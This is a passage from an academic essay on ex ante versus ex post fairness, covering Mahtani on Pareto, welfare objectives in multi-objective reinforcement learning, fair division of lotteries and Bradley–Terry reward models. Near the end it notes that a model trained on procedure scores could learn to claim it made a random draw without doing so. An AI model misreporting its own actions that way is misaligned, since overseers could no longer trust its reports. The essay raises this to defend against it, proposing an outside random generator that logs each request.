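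Patients' real names would not settle which descriptions Penelope should use, because "Ms Smith" is a real name too, and Penelope may know more about the woman in the waiting room than about Alice. Such cases are not rare, since whenever a coin has landed out of sight, we can speak of "the person who is Alice if it landed heads and Belinda if it landed tails". Mahtani argues that choosing one set of descriptions as the right one would itself be a moral decision, and ex ante Pareto was attractive because it seemed to require no such decisions.

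On the *subvaluationist* reading, a policy is better for everyone if it is better for each person under at least one set of descriptions of the people involved. Suppose Ann would get 4.1 and Bob nothing under Give to Ann, while each would get 2 under Split. Let "Frank" be whoever is Ann if the hidden coin landed heads and Bob if it landed tails, and let "Fred" be the other person. Frank and Fred each have an even chance of being Ann, so each expects 2.05 under Give to Ann, rather than 2 under Split. Give to Ann therefore counts as better for everyone, although Bob is certain to get nothing. Almost any policy with a higher expected total counts as better for everyone by the same method, so this reading turns ex ante Pareto into utilitarianism. Mahtani rejects it as uncharitable, because the point of the principle was to consider each person separately.

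Mahtani prefers the *supervaluationist* reading, on which a policy must be better under every set of descriptions. This is much harder to satisfy. It requires that the change for whoever gains least or loses most in each state, averaged over the states, is not negative. Gambles that leave everyone equally well off can still pass, so ex post prioritarians still violate the principle when they turn down Shared gamble with a prize of 4.2. But Teresa's risky medicine no longer passes, because "the child who will do worse" expects 0.65 from it and 0.8 from the equal medicine. An egalitarian can therefore refuse the risky medicine without violating ex ante Pareto.

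This reading also weakens the condition that led Fleurbaey back to a weighted sum. That condition approves a gamble if it benefits those who take it and leaves everyone else's utility fixed. In one of Mahtani's examples, Martha can have 4 for certain or an even chance of 9 or 0, and Neil has 15 whatever happens. Consider "whoever is Neil if Martha would win and Martha if she would lose". This person expects 7.5 if Martha gambles and 9.5 if she doesn't, so the gamble is worse under this description, although it is better for Martha under her own name.

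The drawback is that the principle no longer supports many arrangements that people sensibly want. If half a dose were worth 6, Alice and Belinda would both expect to gain from splitting the dose, but Ms Smith would lose, so the principle would not recommend splitting it. It would not recommend insurance either, because anyone who turns out not to need it would have been better off without it.

Theories that apply fairness to people's expectations have the same problem. Under the square-root rule, Coin scores 2.83 if we describe the two people as Ann and Bob, but 2 if we describe them as the winner and the loser. A defender of the coin could follow Steuwer and answer that nobody is the loser until the coin lands. Mahtani would not accept this, because she allows descriptions that depend on a future roll of a die. The answer also doesn't help when the facts are already settled but unknown.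 For a woman with an undetected tumour, screening may be worse in expectation if we describe her by name, but better if we describe her as the woman with the tumour.

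## Where a learning system's objective takes the average

A reinforcement-learning system can serve several people if its designer gives it a separate reward for each. A person's *return* is the sum of their rewards over one *episode*, a single run of the task, with later rewards usually counting slightly less. The designer can then use the ex ante or the ex post planner's formula, with u and v now standing for Ann's and Bob's returns. Researchers call the ex ante formula, W(E[u], E[v]), the *scalarised expected return*, and the ex post formula, E[W(u, v)], the *expected scalarised return*. Plainer names are *welfare of expected returns* and *expected welfare*. In both formulas, E averages over chance events in the system's surroundings and any randomness in its policy.

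*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) recommends expected welfare when each episode matters by itself. For example, a patient weighing a possible cure against side effects cares about their own result, not the average result. The paper recommends welfare of expected returns when the same person goes through many episodes, like a commuter who accepts a rare slow day for a faster journey on most others. Both examples have one beneficiary with several goals. With several beneficiaries, the number of episodes is a poor guide, because a hospital may run one policy a thousand times on a thousand different patients, each of whom gets only their own result.

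### One choice between Ann and Bob

Suppose a policy makes a single choice. It gives Ann a return of 4 with probability p, and otherwise gives Bob a return of 4. Ann then expects 4p and Bob expects 4(1 − p). Let W treat the two alike and be strictly concave, so that its value halfway between two points is higher than the average of its values at those points. Since (2, 2) lies halfway between (4p, 4(1 − p)) and its mirror image,

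W(2, 2) > ½W(4p, 4(1 − p)) + ½W(4(1 − p), 4p) = W(4p, 4(1 − p))

for every p except one half. Welfare of expected returns is therefore highest when the policy tosses a fair coin. Expected welfare is

p·W(4, 0) + (1 − p)·W(0, 4) = W(4, 0)

whatever p is, because W(0, 4) equals W(4, 0). Under the square-root rule, welfare of expected returns rises from 2 at p = 0 to 2.83 at p = ½ and falls back to 2 at p = 1, while expected welfare is 2 throughout.

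So only welfare of expected returns gives the designer a reason to make the policy randomize. This remains true if W favours one of the two people, because expected welfare is then a sloping straight line in p and is highest when the policy always chooses that person. A designer who shares Diamond's preference for the coin has to average the returns before applying W.

### What a single reward can express

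Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one reward and a *Markov decision process*, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action taken. With finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy never randomizes, though a randomized policy can tie with it. If a policy chooses randomly between two actions in some state, the expected return is a weighted average of the expected returns from the two actions, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. The designer can therefore replace the random choice with the better action in every state without lowering the expected return.

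The best policy for expected welfare also doesn't need to randomize, but its choices may have to depend on what has happened so far in the episode. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) converts objectives of this type into ordinary ones by treating the whole history of an episode as the current state and giving all the reward at the end.

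A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the latest step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask which tasks a designer can express through such rewards. A task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of possible histories, and for each kind they find examples that no Markov reward captures. They also give efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or show that none exists. In one example, a system chooses between two actions in each of two states, and every policy is acceptable except the one that takes the second action in both states. A rule against passing Bob over twice has this structure. Under a Markov reward, if the second action is as good as the first in each state, then taking it in both must be as good too, so no Markov reward can make the three acceptable policies equally good and the fourth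 worse.

Some of the failures matter less, such as one in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) where no reward can rank one policy above another because the two differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. Using several rewards helps. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of policies that don't randomize, some combination of rewards can pick out that set.

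Coin randomizes, so it falls outside the tasks that Abel and colleagues consider. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) includes randomized policies and compares 17 kinds of objective by the policy rankings they can produce. If the designer may choose any rewards and any function W, expected welfare produces exactly the rankings that come from scoring each complete episode and averaging the scores. Welfare of expected returns produces all of those rankings and others as well. One of the others comes from the goal of reaching some result with a probability of at least one half, with no credit for a higher probability. Averaged scores cannot represent this goal, because if the result scores better than the alternatives, a higher probability of it is always better. Similarly, no pair of scores for "Ann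 wins" and "Bob wins" can make an even chance of each better than a certain win for either.

Subramani and colleagues connect this to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. For a finite set of complete episodes, the theorem implies that averaged scores can represent a ranking exactly when the ranking obeys the theorem's axioms, including independence. Someone who rejects independence for society therefore needs an objective other than an average of episode scores.

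Broome's way of keeping both independence and the coin is hard to apply here. He would score "Bob lost after a fair draw" above "Bob was passed over", but the record of an episode may be identical in the two cases, so the reward would have to depend on the policy's probabilities as well as its actions. Subramani and colleagues call objectives like this *regularised* reinforcement learning, and prove that scores for episodes cannot reproduce every such objective.

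The proof that welfare of expected returns is more general does not establish that the ex ante view contains the ex post view as a special case. It allows the designer to add rewards, up to one for every combination of state, action and next state, and it covers only policies that depend on the current state alone. With only Ann's and Bob's rewards, Coin and Split still tie, and the designer would have to add a reward that records unequal results to break the tie.

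Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single Markov reward cannot express most tasks that involve several objectives, attitudes to risk, or modal conditions. Modal tasks depend on what the system could have done as well as on what it did. When welfare is a function of expected returns, Harsanyi's theorem explains the result for several objectives. A single reward ranks lotteries over episodes by an average, so the only welfare functions it can express are weighted sums.

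### One run or many

The two objectives come closer together when the same people go through many independent rounds and the designer applies W to their totals or averages over all the rounds. Suppose a policy gives 4 to Ann or Bob in each round, and the square-root rule applies to what each person receives per round on average. These are the expected-welfare scores for tossing a fair coin every round and for alternating between the two people:

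| Rounds | Toss every round | Alternate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 2.79 | 2.83 |
| 100 | 2.82 | 2.83 |

The tossing policy scores 2.83 on welfare of expected returns, however many rounds there are. Its expected welfare approaches the same figure as the rounds increase, because the tosses tend to even out. Expected welfare also gives a reason to prefer alternating, which requires memory instead of a coin. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point with a shopping assistant for a household that disagrees about desserts. To be fair, the assistant must consider who got their favourite last week.

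Luck evens out only for people who take part in all the rounds. If each round has a new pair, one person in each pair ends up with 4 and the other with 0, and average welfare is still 2 after a million rounds. It also stays at 2 if a single toss settles every round. This could happen if chance events during training decide which user a policy favours for as long as it is in use.

Mutti and colleagues measure the gap for a broad class called *convex* reinforcement learning, in which the objective is a curved function of how much time the system spends in each state. Welfare belongs to this class if each person's return is a sum of rewards for the states visited. Most methods apply the function to the average over infinitely many episodes, but a trading strategy or a course of treatment may run only once. Suppose the designer uses a policy that is best for infinitely many episodes when there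 will be only n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no larger than

4LT√(2S·log(4T/δ)/n)

where T is the number of steps in an episode, S is the number of states, and L is a limit on how steep the function can be. Four times as many episodes halve this bound. The bound doesn't apply to the square-root rule, which is infinitely steep at zero, although the scores in the table still converge.

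Mutti and colleagues also tested single episodes in three small simulations, with 1,000 runs of each. In one, the system had six steps to spread evenly over three states. The policy that was best for infinitely many episodes chose at random in every state and sometimes spread the steps unevenly. The policy that was best for one episode based its actions on the states already visited, never randomized, and spread the steps evenly in every run. The other two simulations, of a cautious investor and a system that imitates an expert, gave similar results. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of an episode, so the best policy for one episode may be much harder to find.

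### Algorithms for each objective

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* maximizes expected *Nash welfare*, the geometric mean of people's returns. By this measure, giving two users slightly less than a half each for certain is better than giving 1 to one of them at random and 0 to the other, because the geometric mean of 1 and 0 is 0. But both users would expect slightly more from the random policy, so choosing the certain one violates ex ante Pareto.

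The same paper proves that maximizing expected Nash welfare is hard even when the environment is deterministic. In the proof, a policy receives indivisible items one at a time and gives each to one of several users. Finding the best policy requires finding the best division of the items, which no efficient algorithm can approximate arbitrarily closely unless P = NP. Welfare of expected returns is easier to maximize because a lottery can split indivisible items in expectation. If three identical items must go to two users, the policy can toss a coin for the third, so that each user's expected share is one and a half items, although one user will still end up with two and the other with one.

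The paper's algorithm, Welfare Q-learning, estimates each user's future returns after each possible action, adds the returns that user has already received, and picks the action with the highest resulting welfare. It isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, but in two simulated environments it beat policies that maximize a weighted sum and a version of itself that ignored past returns.

*FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) maximizes welfare of expected returns using only recorded data. Its objective depends on how often the policy takes each action in each state, and expected returns are linear in those frequencies. If the welfare function W is concave, the optimization problem is convex, so a search can't get stuck at a local maximum that is worse than the best solution. If W is a sum of logarithms, the solution weights each person's rewards by the reciprocal of that person's expected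 return, so a person with half the expected return of another gets twice the weight.

In one test, Kim and colleagues trained a system to move through four rooms containing three goals, each of which benefits a different party. The training data came from 300 runs of a policy that moved at random. A version that maximized the total headed for the nearest goal and scored 0.5 on Jain's index, which is 1 when returns are equal. The version with logarithms scored 0.996, and its total was only about 5% lower. But an even split of expected returns doesn't guarantee an even split in any one run. In Coin, for example, Jain's index is 1 for the expected returns but only 0.5 for the returns after either result of the toss.

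A system that learns one step at a time can also have trouble maximizing the welfare of expected returns. Ding and colleagues use a simulated spacecraft that carries cargo from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. It should complete at least 88% of its missions and, within that limit, be as fast as possible. On each leg, a slow route always succeeds and a direct route succeeds 90% of the time. The best policy is to go out directly and return slowly, which completes 90% of missions. But a learner that considers only what happens after B will take the direct route home, because it is faster and its 90% chance of success exceeds the required 88%. The overall success rate then falls to 81%.

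To choose correctly at B, the algorithm has to count the missions that never reached B. The planner who refuses to toss the coin again likewise has to count the half of the plan that didn't happen. Expected welfare requires a record of the actual past, whereas welfare of expected returns requires information about pasts that did not occur. Ding and colleagues tried several remedies and found limits to each. The threshold is part of the problem, because a small error in an estimate can switch the craft to a completely different route.

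### Whether expected welfare can ensure fairness

When the welfare function W is concave, expected welfare is never higher than the welfare of expected returns. Researchers interpret this inequality in opposite ways, depending on which quantity they think matters. Mutti and colleagues treat averaging returns first as an approximation that causes errors when a policy runs only a few times. Kim and colleagues want to maximize the welfare of expected returns, and they describe expected welfare as a lower bound on it.

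*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* goes further. It averages each person's returns before applying the welfare function, on the grounds that expected welfare "cannot theoretically ensure fairness" because the welfare function is nonlinear. But nonlinearity only explains why the two objectives can disagree, and the conclusion follows only if fairness already means fairness in what people can expect. The paper uses a rank-weighted welfare function, like the rule with weights of 2 and 1. Under that rule, the welfare of expected returns is 6 for Coin and 5.7 for a certain 1.9 for each person, so a system that maximizes it will choose Coin, although one person is sure to get nothing. Expected welfare is only 4 for Coin, so a system that maximizes expected welfare will choose the equal result.

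A better argument for the claim is that expected welfare gives "Give to Ann" and "Coin" the same score. A system that maximizes it may therefore favour Ann in every episode, and will do so if her prize is slightly larger than Bob's. If the same two people return every day, the designer can fix this by treating all the days as one episode, because alternating then scores highest. The designer can't do this when there is only one good to give, and needs the other objective if Bob is to have a chance.

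The paper's method also fits poorly with its stated objective. The paper argues that the best action depends on the rewards people have already received in the episode, and it trains a network that takes those rewards as input. Maximizing expected welfare does require tracking past rewards. But the paper's stated objective is the welfare of expected returns, which depends only on how often the policy takes each action in each state, so a randomized policy that ignores past rewards can do as well as any other.

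In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) also maximize the welfare of expected returns. They show that randomized policies can be fairer than deterministic ones, as we would expect from the single choice between Ann and Bob. But they describe *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* as using the scalarised expected return, although that paper explicitly maximizes expected welfare. It is therefore safer to check an algorithm's formula than to rely on the label given to its objective.

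### Dividing goods of uncertain value

Goods can have uncertain value even when nobody tosses a coin to divide them. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (Igarashi and Oh, 2026) gives an example in which Tina wants only tuna, Sam wants only salmon, and they must divide three fishing grounds. Two grounds are well known, and each yields 5 tons of tuna and 5 tons of salmon. The third is unexplored. For each species, independently, there is a 1% chance that it holds 1,000 tons and a 99% chance that it holds none.

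If Tina takes the two known grounds and Sam takes the unexplored one, each expects 10 tons and neither would expect more from the other's share. But after they fish, Sam will envy Tina unless his ground holds salmon, and Tina will envy Sam if it holds tuna. The probability that nobody envies anyone is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If instead each takes one known ground and Sam also takes the unexplored one, Tina envies Sam beforehand, because she expects 5 tons from her own share and would expect 15 from his. But the probability that nobody envies anyone afterwards is 0.99.

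The contrast depends partly on measuring fairness by the probability that nobody feels envy, which ignores how strong the envy is. In the remaining 1% of cases, the second division leaves Tina with 5 tons of tuna while Sam's grounds hold 1,005. The conflict disappears if catches follow Poisson distributions, a standard model for counting events, and each ground has the same average for both species. A division without envy in expectation then also has the best possible chance of being free of envy afterwards.

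Igarashi and Oh prove another agreement for Nash welfare, which they define as the product of people's utilities. In their model those utilities are independent, so the expected product equals the product of the expectations. This result depends on using the product rather than its root, the geometric mean. Suppose Ann and Bob each have an independent, even chance of 4 or 0. The expected product is 4, the same as for Split. But the expected geometric mean is 1, against 2 for Split, because both people win only a quarter of the time. The product and the geometric mean rank outcomes in the same order when there is no uncertainty, but their averages can rank options differently, so a designer who chooses "Nash welfare" has to specify which one the system should average.

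The ex ante test can also fail to distinguish between very different lotteries. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (Chen and Long, 2026) studies goods that arrive one at a time and must go to someone immediately. Giving every good to one randomly chosen person is exactly fair in expectation, and so is drawing a separate lot for each good. However, no rule can guarantee even a small fraction of the usual fairness standards in every possible result.

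Chen and Long therefore look at the average fairness of the actual results. They measure the fraction of a proportional share that the worst-off person reaches after adding one good from someone else's bundle. With separate lots, the worst-case average of this fraction falls towards zero as the number of people grows. Their rule passes goods along a line of people and uses quotas to coordinate who keeps them. For large groups, it keeps this average at or above about 0.38, while everyone's expectations remain exactly equal.

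*Ex-ante versus Ex-post* finds a similar difference when a planner chooses a site for a shared facility based on where people say they live. Suppose one person lives at −1 on a line and another at 1. If the planner chooses the midpoint, each travels a distance of 1, but the person at 1 can claim to live at 3 and have the facility placed at their own home. Choosing one of the two homes at random removes this incentive to lie. Each person's expected distance is still 1, so the ex ante measure is unchanged. The ex post measure doubles, because one person always travels 2.

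For any number of people on a line, placing the facility at the leftmost or rightmost home at random minimizes the largest expected cost (the ex ante measure). This measure is easy to satisfy on a line, since the lottery achieves the optimum even though the person at the opposite end always has to cross the whole distance. For the expected largest cost (the ex post measure), no rule that makes honesty the best strategy can guarantee less than 1.5 times the optimum. In a plane, the best known rule for the ex ante measure stays within 1.598 times the optimum, while no rule can do better than 1.605 times for the ex post one. As the number of dimensions grows, both ratios approach 2, which a planner can achieve by letting one fixed person choose the site.

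## What a reward model learns from comparing outcomes and from comparing lotteries

The algorithms in the previous section need numerical rewards, and developers often use the Bradley–Terry model to learn these from people's comparisons. If r(x) is the score of x, the probability that a rater prefers x to y is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x)))

The gap between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other:

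r(x) − r(y) = log(P / (1 − P))

A 73% majority gives a score gap of 1, and an 88% majority gives a gap of 2. Developers choose the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

### Spacing from disagreement

Suppose raters compare outcomes for Ann and Bob, and 95% prefer 2 each to 0 each, while 80% prefer 4 each to 2 each. The odds are 19 to 1 and 4 to 1, so the score gaps are log 19, or 2.94, and log 4, or 1.39. If 0 each scores zero, 2 each scores 2.94 and 4 each scores 4.33. Shared gamble then has an expected score of half of 4.33, or 2.17, and Split has 2.94. A policy that maximizes the expected score therefore chooses Split, although Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the two. It would choose the gamble only if the chance of 4 each were above 68%.

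This resembles the caution of an ex post prioritarian, who would require a 71% chance under the square-root rule. But the raters expressed no view about risk or about giving priority to the badly off. The second gap is smaller only because more raters disagreed, and some of those may have misread the question or thought that 2 each was enough. If 95% had also preferred 4 each to 2 each, the gaps would have been equal and the gamble would have tied with Split.

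Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what unlimited data of different kinds could reveal about a reward function. When raters always choose the result with the higher total reward, their choices reveal how the results rank, but not necessarily how far apart their rewards are. When their choices vary exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula requires, how often they choose each result reveals the size of those gaps too. Raters who are inconsistent in this way therefore provide more information than perfectly consistent ones. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends on the precise form of the raters' errors, and that many other kinds of error would not have this effect.

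It also depends on asking about the same pair many times, whereas most datasets for language models have one label per pair. The formula treats a single label as a unanimous vote, which it fits best with an infinite gap. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that the gaps stay finite partly because neural networks tend to give similar responses similar scores. The size of the gaps therefore depends partly on the network's design.

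### Spacing from lotteries

If raters obey expected utility theory, their choices between lotteries give us another way to fix the spacing. For each outcome, we find the lottery between 4 each and 0 each that a rater considers equally good. The chance of 4 each in that lottery is the outcome's position on a scale from 0 to 1, just as a three-quarters chance of Cardiff fixed the position of Bangkok. If raters sometimes make mistakes, we can use the chance at which they split evenly between the outcome and the lottery. An even split means equal scores in the Bradley–Terry model and in any other model whose errors are equally likely in either direction. Skalse and colleagues prove that a complete ranking of lotteries fixes everything about the total rewards except their zero and unit.

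These positions also show what kind of fairness a rater has in mind:

| Rater's rule | Position of "Ann 4, Bob 0" | Position of "Ann 2, Bob 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ex post prioritarian (square root) | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Expected equivalent (square root) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Total plus worst-off | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The last three raters rank the four outcomes in the same order, with 4 each at the top, then 2 each, then "Ann 4, Bob 0", then 0 each. A developer who collects only these rankings can't tell the raters apart, even though only the prioritarian prefers Split to Shared gamble.

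Many people do not obey expected utility theory, however, and a learner that assumes they do can mistake their attitude to risk for a judgment about outcomes. Tung, Wu and colleagues test this in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026), using a simulated robot that moves among pedestrians. Each action the robot could take can lead to a range of results, which differ in how far the robot gets, how close it comes to people and whether it hits anyone. Simulated users compare the actions. Some maximize expected utility, while others follow *cumulative prospect theory*, a model of human choice in which people give too much weight to rare events and mind losses more than they value equal gains.

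Under the milder of the two prospect-theory settings, simulated users treat a 1% chance of a loss as about 6%. A learner that assumes expected utility can match their choices only by scoring a collision as several times worse than they think it is. It then also uses this inflated score when a collision is likely, even though these users treat a 50% chance as about 46%. In the simulations, learners chose better actions when the model they assumed, prospect theory or expected utility, matched how the user made choices. Tung and colleagues have not yet tested the method on people.

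### Why order is not enough

Spacing matters even if a rater never sees a lottery, because a language model answers many prompts and an improvement on one may come at the cost of another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method that uses only ordinal comparisons (which response is better, but not by how much) can always find the model its developer would most prefer. The proof needs only two models and two prompts:

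1. The first model gives the better answer to one prompt, and the second model gives the better answer to the other.
2. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but they disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models.
3. Both developers would produce exactly the same comparisons, so any training method must select the same model for both.
4. That model is the wrong one for one of them.

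For example, one model might correct a dangerous medical error while the other improves the style of two harmless answers. A count of wins favours the second model by two to one. Choosing between the models has the same structure as choosing between lotteries, with prompts as the states of the world. Whitfill and Slocum use this equivalence to derive a scoring rule from the axioms of expected utility.

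The theorem treats each comparison as a fixed fact about which answer is better, so it doesn't rule out inferring how much better it is from how often raters disagree. Whitfill and Slocum argue against that inference separately. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with such a mistake, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model would assign both improvements about the same value.

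They propose asking raters how much of a fixed budget they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments, and raters reported that each one took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. For example, raters valued replacing a spreadsheet error message with a real answer at 6.34, and replacing a definition of "nuclear family" with a slightly more formal one at 0.13.

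Whitfill and Slocum tested the data by adapting *direct preference optimization*, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In a small experiment, raters judged pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so they could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for training on ordinary comparisons. With full-scale training, the payment version won 5.9% of its contests against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 3.80% for the ordinary version. On held-out pairs that differed mainly in style, the ordinary version scored higher, with 66.7% against 55.6%. We would expect this pattern if the payments shifted effort towards more important errors.

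Payments cannot fully replace lotteries, because they measure how a rater trades off an improvement against money. That gives the same spacing between outcomes as lottery choices only if the rater is neutral about risk on the money scale. Whitfill and Slocum also divide each rater's payments by their standard deviation, which stops generous raters from dominating but discards any real difference in how much raters care. They do not have to decide whose stakes should count for more, because they are trying to recover one developer's preferences, but a developer who used the same data to balance different users' interests would have to.

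### Adding up different people's scores

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) studies what happens when raters have different preferences and the developer fits one score to all of them. Suppose 70% of people gain 1 from an option and 30% lose 10. The average is −2.3, so a utilitarian would reject the option. But each person in the majority chooses it 73% of the time, while the minority almost never does. Overall, people choose it 51.2% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model gives it a positive score. If the minority lost 1,000 instead of 10, the score would hardly change.

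This happens because the probability of choosing the option can't fall below zero, however strongly someone objects. Under some assumptions about the data, Aouad and colleagues show that the standard method weights people by how variable their choices are, so people who are sure of their preferences count for less. Their alternative uses only which option wins more often in each comparison. It recovers the order of the average utilities if people's deviations from the average are symmetric. In simulations with language models imitating survey respondents, it reduced disagreement with the population's average ranking from 12% to 8%. It doesn't help the minority in the example, though, because 51.2% is still a majority and the deviations are far from symmetric.

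Aouad and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify maximizing average utility, but they note in a footnote that their utilities are defined over outcomes that are certain, whereas Harsanyi's are defined over lotteries. Harsanyi proved that society should add up utilities whose spacing comes from each person's choices under risk. Utilities whose spacing comes from how consistently people choose between certain outcomes can differ from these, as they did for 2 each, and the theorem does not justify adding them up. A developer who adds them up needs a separate argument that consistency measures how much someone stands to gain or lose.

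### Raters who prefer the coin

If raters prefer Coin to both "Ann 4, Bob 0" and "Ann 0, Bob 4", then unlike in the earlier cases, no rewards for those two outcomes can match their preferences. Coin's expected reward is the average of the two rewards, so it can't be higher than both.

Suppose 80% of raters prefer Coin to Ann's winning outright, and 80% prefer it to Bob's winning outright. If Ann's winning scores A and Bob's winning scores B, the two percentages that the Bradley–Terry model predicts depend on (B − A)/2 and (A − B)/2, so they always add up to 100%. The best fit sets A equal to B and predicts 50% in both cases, which is 30 points too low. A richer model of risk attitudes doesn't help, because in the prospect theory that Tung and colleagues use, a lottery between two equally good outcomes is still exactly as good as either.

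If the raters had compared only finished outcomes, they would have split evenly. Equal scores would have fitted their answers perfectly, and the developer would have seen no sign of a problem. So a good fit to comparisons of outcomes is no evidence that raters are indifferent to chances.

Some people do choose the coin when they can. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) uses choices by 132 people, each of whom judged 40 pairs of patients competing for one kidney. One version of the data offers only the two patients, and another adds the option "Flip a coin". Dickerson and colleagues trained four open language models to predict these choices. None chose the coin before training. Afterwards they did, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the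 coin.

Dickerson and colleagues interpret the coin toss as a sign of indecision. It might also express a belief that both patients deserve a chance, and the data can't show which, because the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. A clearer test would use two identical patients and give the toss a small disadvantage. For instance, the kidney could last slightly longer if the rater picked someone. A rater with no preference between the patients would then pick, while one who valued fair chances might still toss.

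### Scoring the procedure

A developer can fit a preference for the coin by scoring how the good was allocated as well as who received it. This applies Broome's redescription of outcomes to training data. "Ann 4, Bob 0 after a fair draw" and "Ann 4, Bob 0 because the system picked Ann" are then separate items. If 80% of raters prefer the first, it scores 1.39 higher than the second. The same holds for Bob, so Coin scores 1.39 more than picking either person.

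The reward model then needs information about things that did not happen. Whether Bob lost a fair draw depends on his probability of winning, which the final allocation doesn't show. It also depends on whether the draw was binding, because a system that tosses again until Ann wins has not given Bob an even chance. The model also needs information about which options were available, since Bob has less reason to complain of being passed over if only Ann could have used the good.

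Raters who see only an outcome may make their own assumptions about what else could have happened. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes independence as the principle that unrealized alternatives are irrelevant, and points out that people often consider such alternatives when they judge a sequence of events. Pitis therefore starts from preferences over possible futures instead of finished histories. Raters' assumptions also make comparisons of outcomes harder to interpret. If half the raters who see "Ann 4, Bob 0" assume a random draw and the rest assume favouritism, the fitted score mixes judgments of two different situations.

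A language model's statement that it made a random draw is weak evidence that it did, because a model trained on such scores could learn to write that it had tossed a coin without doing so. Dickerson and colleagues also cite earlier findings that language models are bad at choosing randomly in games such as rock-paper-scissors. It would be safer to have the system request a number from an outside random generator that records every request. This also helps with the problem that an episode doesn't show randomness inside a policy, because the request and its result become part of the history, where an ordinary reward can depend on them.

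If every procedure gets its own score, the reward model can fit any set of choices but can't predict what raters would say about a new procedure. The developer could instead add a bonus proportional to the smaller of the two people's chances. If the bonus for an even draw is 1.39, the bonus for a draw that Ann wins three times in four is 0.69, and the model predicts that 67% of raters would prefer that draw to picking Ann. The developer could test the rule by asking raters to choose between the two. If chances have diminishing returns, as in Bradley and Stefánsson's theory, the true figure might be higher.

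### Risks to people who are not the rater

The raters who compare responses often won't bear the consequences. If they see only finished results, the differences between the rewards the model learns for those results determine how much risk the system will impose on third parties, and these differences are least reliable where the harm is greatest.

For the 1,000 strangers in the discussion of imposed risks, suppose 99% of raters prefer no deaths to one death, 99% prefer one death to 1,000, and the remaining 1% are careless. Each gap in score is then log 99, or 4.60. If no deaths scores 0, one death scores −4.60 and 1,000 deaths score −9.19, only twice as bad. A policy that maximized the expected score would choose a 49% chance of killing all 1,000 over one certain death, even if no rater held that view.

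Lottery comparisons would expose the error. The developer could ask raters to choose between one certain death and various chances of 1,000 deaths. If raters split evenly at a 1-in-1,000 chance, the scores should be proportional to the number of deaths. If they split evenly at a smaller chance, they especially want to avoid a catastrophe. But the developer must specify how the risks are connected, because each of 1,000 strangers has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying both when one of them, chosen at random, is certain to die and when there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that they all die.

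Lottery comparisons also record the risks that raters would impose on others, which those others might not accept. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) propose modeling each person's choices with a separate Bradley–Terry formula instead of pooling all the feedback. They then maximize a weighted sum of everyone's utility, with optional limits on the harm to any individual or group. They illustrate the method with human judgments about kidneys, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems.

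This gives third parties a place in the objective if someone asks them. But Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's welfare as an average over all the decisions the system will make, compared with choosing at random. A limit on harm to Bob therefore applies only to his average, and a single decision could still go very badly for him. The approach also keeps the Bradley–Terry spacing within each person, so someone who answers very consistently counts as having more at stake. Pooled fitting has the opposite bias and gives that person less weight.

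### Training on both kinds of comparison

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained one reward model on comparisons of both outcomes and lotteries. Tung and colleagues use only actions with uncertain results, and Whitfill and Slocum suggest lottery choices as future work. *Utility Engineering* (2025) covers both kinds of comparison, but it asks language models instead of people, and it measures the models' preferences without training on them. It finds that larger models place a value on a lottery that is closer to the expected value of its outcomes. Developers who replace human raters with large models may therefore get answers that fit a reward defined on outcomes better than people's answers would. But the standard lotteries it describes, such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0", do not show whether a model would toss a coin to choose between two patients.

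If the Bradley–Terry formula is exactly right, adding lotteries should make no difference, because the frequencies of raters' choices between outcomes already fix the spacing between scores. The main use of lotteries may therefore be to test the formula. In the example with Ann and Bob, the frequencies put 2 each at 68% of the way from 0 each to 4 each. If raters chose Split and Shared gamble equally often, the lotteries would put it at 50%. One set of scores can't match both, so the developer could infer that the frequencies didn't reflect value alone.

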